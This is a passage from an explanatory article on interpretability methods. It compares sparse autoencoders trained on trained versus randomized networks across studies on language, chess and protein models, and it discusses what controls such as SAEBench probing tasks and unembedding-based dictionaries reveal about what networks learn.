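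Under the preservation account, an SAE trained on a random network is working correctly. Heap et al. acknowledge that it might be faithfully describing the little that such a network does. But it would be wrong to treat a high score as evidence that the network had learned something.

### Comparisons that trained networks won

Description scores can sometimes distinguish a trained network from a random one. Heap et al. report that the scores did so effectively in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 study of one-layer transformers by Bricken, Templeton and others at Anthropic. They see this as consistent with the larger gaps they found in small models. A check that works on a one-layer model may still fail on the much larger models people want to audit.

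A 2024 study of board-game models by Karvonen, Wright and others also found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess than from random ones. The study compared latents with known features of the game. Heap et al. attribute the contrast with their own results to the data. They argue that individual words are rare and correspond to concepts, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

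The scoring method may matter as much. A position on a chessboard depends on all the moves so far, so a latent that responds only to the latest move can't track it. But a latent that responds to a single word can score very well on a fuzzing test.

SAEs trained on a protein language model pass one kind of test and fail the other. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on ESM-2, which reads proteins as sequences of amino acids. They compared each latent with 433 concepts annotated in the Swiss-Prot protein database, such as binding sites and zinc fingers. A latent matched a concept if its F1 score was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. The F1 score combines the share of the latent's activations that are correct with the share of annotated regions it finds.

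In the best layer, 2,548 latents matched some concept. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and trained SAEs on the result, no latents matched a biological concept, though hundreds were each strongly associated with a single type of amino acid. Each amino acid is one token in this model, so the SAE could recover the tokens without any learning in the network, as in Heap et al.'s experiment. But whether an amino acid belongs to a binding site depends on the rest of the protein, and the SAE needed a trained model to recover that.

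Simon and Zou also replaced the latents with ESM-2's neurons, and at most 46 neurons per layer matched a concept. Comparing raw counts exaggerates the SAE's advantage, because each SAE had 10,420 latents and each layer only 320 neurons. At most 24% of latents and 14% of neurons matched in any layer. The latents did cover many more concepts, 143 against 15. The comparison with the shuffled network doesn't have this size imbalance, because its SAEs had just as many latents.

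### Similarity between models

Lan and colleagues used a randomized network to check the claim that SAEs trained on different language models arrange their latents in similar ways. They paired latents that were active on the same tokens, then measured how well one SAE's decoder directions could be lined up with the other's. Their main measure, SVCCA, averages the correlations between the best-matching combinations of dimensions in the two decoders. For one pair of middle layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the latents at random.

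This similarity could have come from the text, since both models processed the same kind of material. Lan and colleagues therefore compared SAEs trained on Pythia-70M with SAEs trained on a version of the model with random weights. The similarity scores were very low at every layer, and the researchers conclude that their method detects structure that the models compute.

A low similarity score against the randomized network could come partly from poor SAEs. After filtering, only about 1% of the latent pairs remained, compared with 10–30% in the main experiments. Lan and colleagues attribute this to the quality of their own SAEs, which they trained on 100 million tokens, while the public SAEs for the same model were trained on about 8 billion. When they compared their SAEs on the trained network with the public ones, two layers showed almost no similarity, even though both sets were trained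 on the same network. Two of their own SAEs with different random initializations had an average similarity of only 0.376 at matching layers.

A further control would compare SAEs trained on two separately randomized networks. The networks would have the same architecture and process the same text but share nothing learned, so any similarity between their SAEs would have to come from the architecture or the text.

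### Classification without a trained network

Most of these experiments measure properties of the latents. The closest to a practical test is a comparison in SAEBench, where Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 10 of Pythia-1B and on the same layer of the untrained model. They ran several of the benchmark's tasks on both sets of SAEs, including classifying texts by language, topic, product type and the author's sentiment.

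Probes on raw activations reached 94% accuracy on the trained network and 84% on the untrained one. Guessing would give 50%, so the probes gained 44 points over guessing on the trained network and 34 on the untrained one. About 77% of the gain on these tasks therefore doesn't require the network to have learned anything.

This is partly because the benchmark averages over all the tokens in a text, and each token still has its own vector in an untrained network. The average is then roughly a scrambled count of the words used, and word counts alone can distinguish French from German or a book review from a phone review. The baseline on this benchmark for a claim about what the network learned is therefore closer to 84% than to 50%.

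The SAE results depended more on whether the network had been trained. SAEs from the trained network did significantly better on most of the benchmark, especially on sparse probing and spurious correlation removal. The untrained network's SAEs did about as well as probes on residual-stream values, or worse, which Karvonen and colleagues take as a sign that these SAEs had not captured meaningful abstract features. The trained network was only slightly ahead on descriptions, which agrees with Heap et al.'s main finding even though Karvonen and colleagues used detection scores. The exception to the trained network's lead was targeted probe perturbation, which, as noted earlier, doesn't allow a fair comparison between the two networks.

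So using a trained network clearly helped the sparse probes, but the test covered only one layer of one model. Karvonen and colleagues used Pythia's starting weights for the random network and didn't match their scale to that of the trained weights. In Heap et al.'s experiments, random networks without this matching looked less like trained ones. Rerunning the test with weights re-randomized at the trained scale would show whether scale contributed to the gap.

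Probing a trained network may not require a trained SAE. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) takes a dictionary directly from the unembedding matrix, the weights that convert a model's last activation into scores for the next token. This requires no text or training. In sparse probing on four datasets with Gemma-3-4B, the dictionary retained 92–100% of a trained SAE's advantage over guessing. At one layer, a probe on a single dictionary entry scored 0.795, compared with 0.797 for a single SAE latent. This result is compatible with SAEBench's because the unembedding matrix is learned when the model is trained. Both results fit the view that such probes depend more on what the network learned than on what the SAE learned.

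### Tasks that a random network can't do

This substitute can't be used to test steering or fact editing. A random network produces meaningless text, so it has no refusal behavior to strengthen, and it can't complete "Paris is in the country of" even before the edit. SAEBench left out its test of removing dangerous knowledge for the same reason, since a model must first answer the questions better than chance. Moving the directions to the trained model wouldn't help, because an SAE on a random network learns directions in that network's activation space, and in the trained model they would be little different from random directions.

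For these tasks, an experimenter could use a checkpoint from partway through the same model's training, when it can already answer the questions but has learned much less than the final model. This would test a narrower claim about how much the later training contributes.

Simon and Zou propose using latents to fill gaps in protein databases. If a latent for zinc fingers is active on a protein without that label, a biologist can check whether the label is missing. An autoencoder trained on the shuffled network could serve as the replacement in this task, but it would probably fail because it had no latents for biological concepts. A more demanding comparison would use the same annotations to train a probe on the trained model's raw activations, then count how many missing labels the probe and the latents each find.
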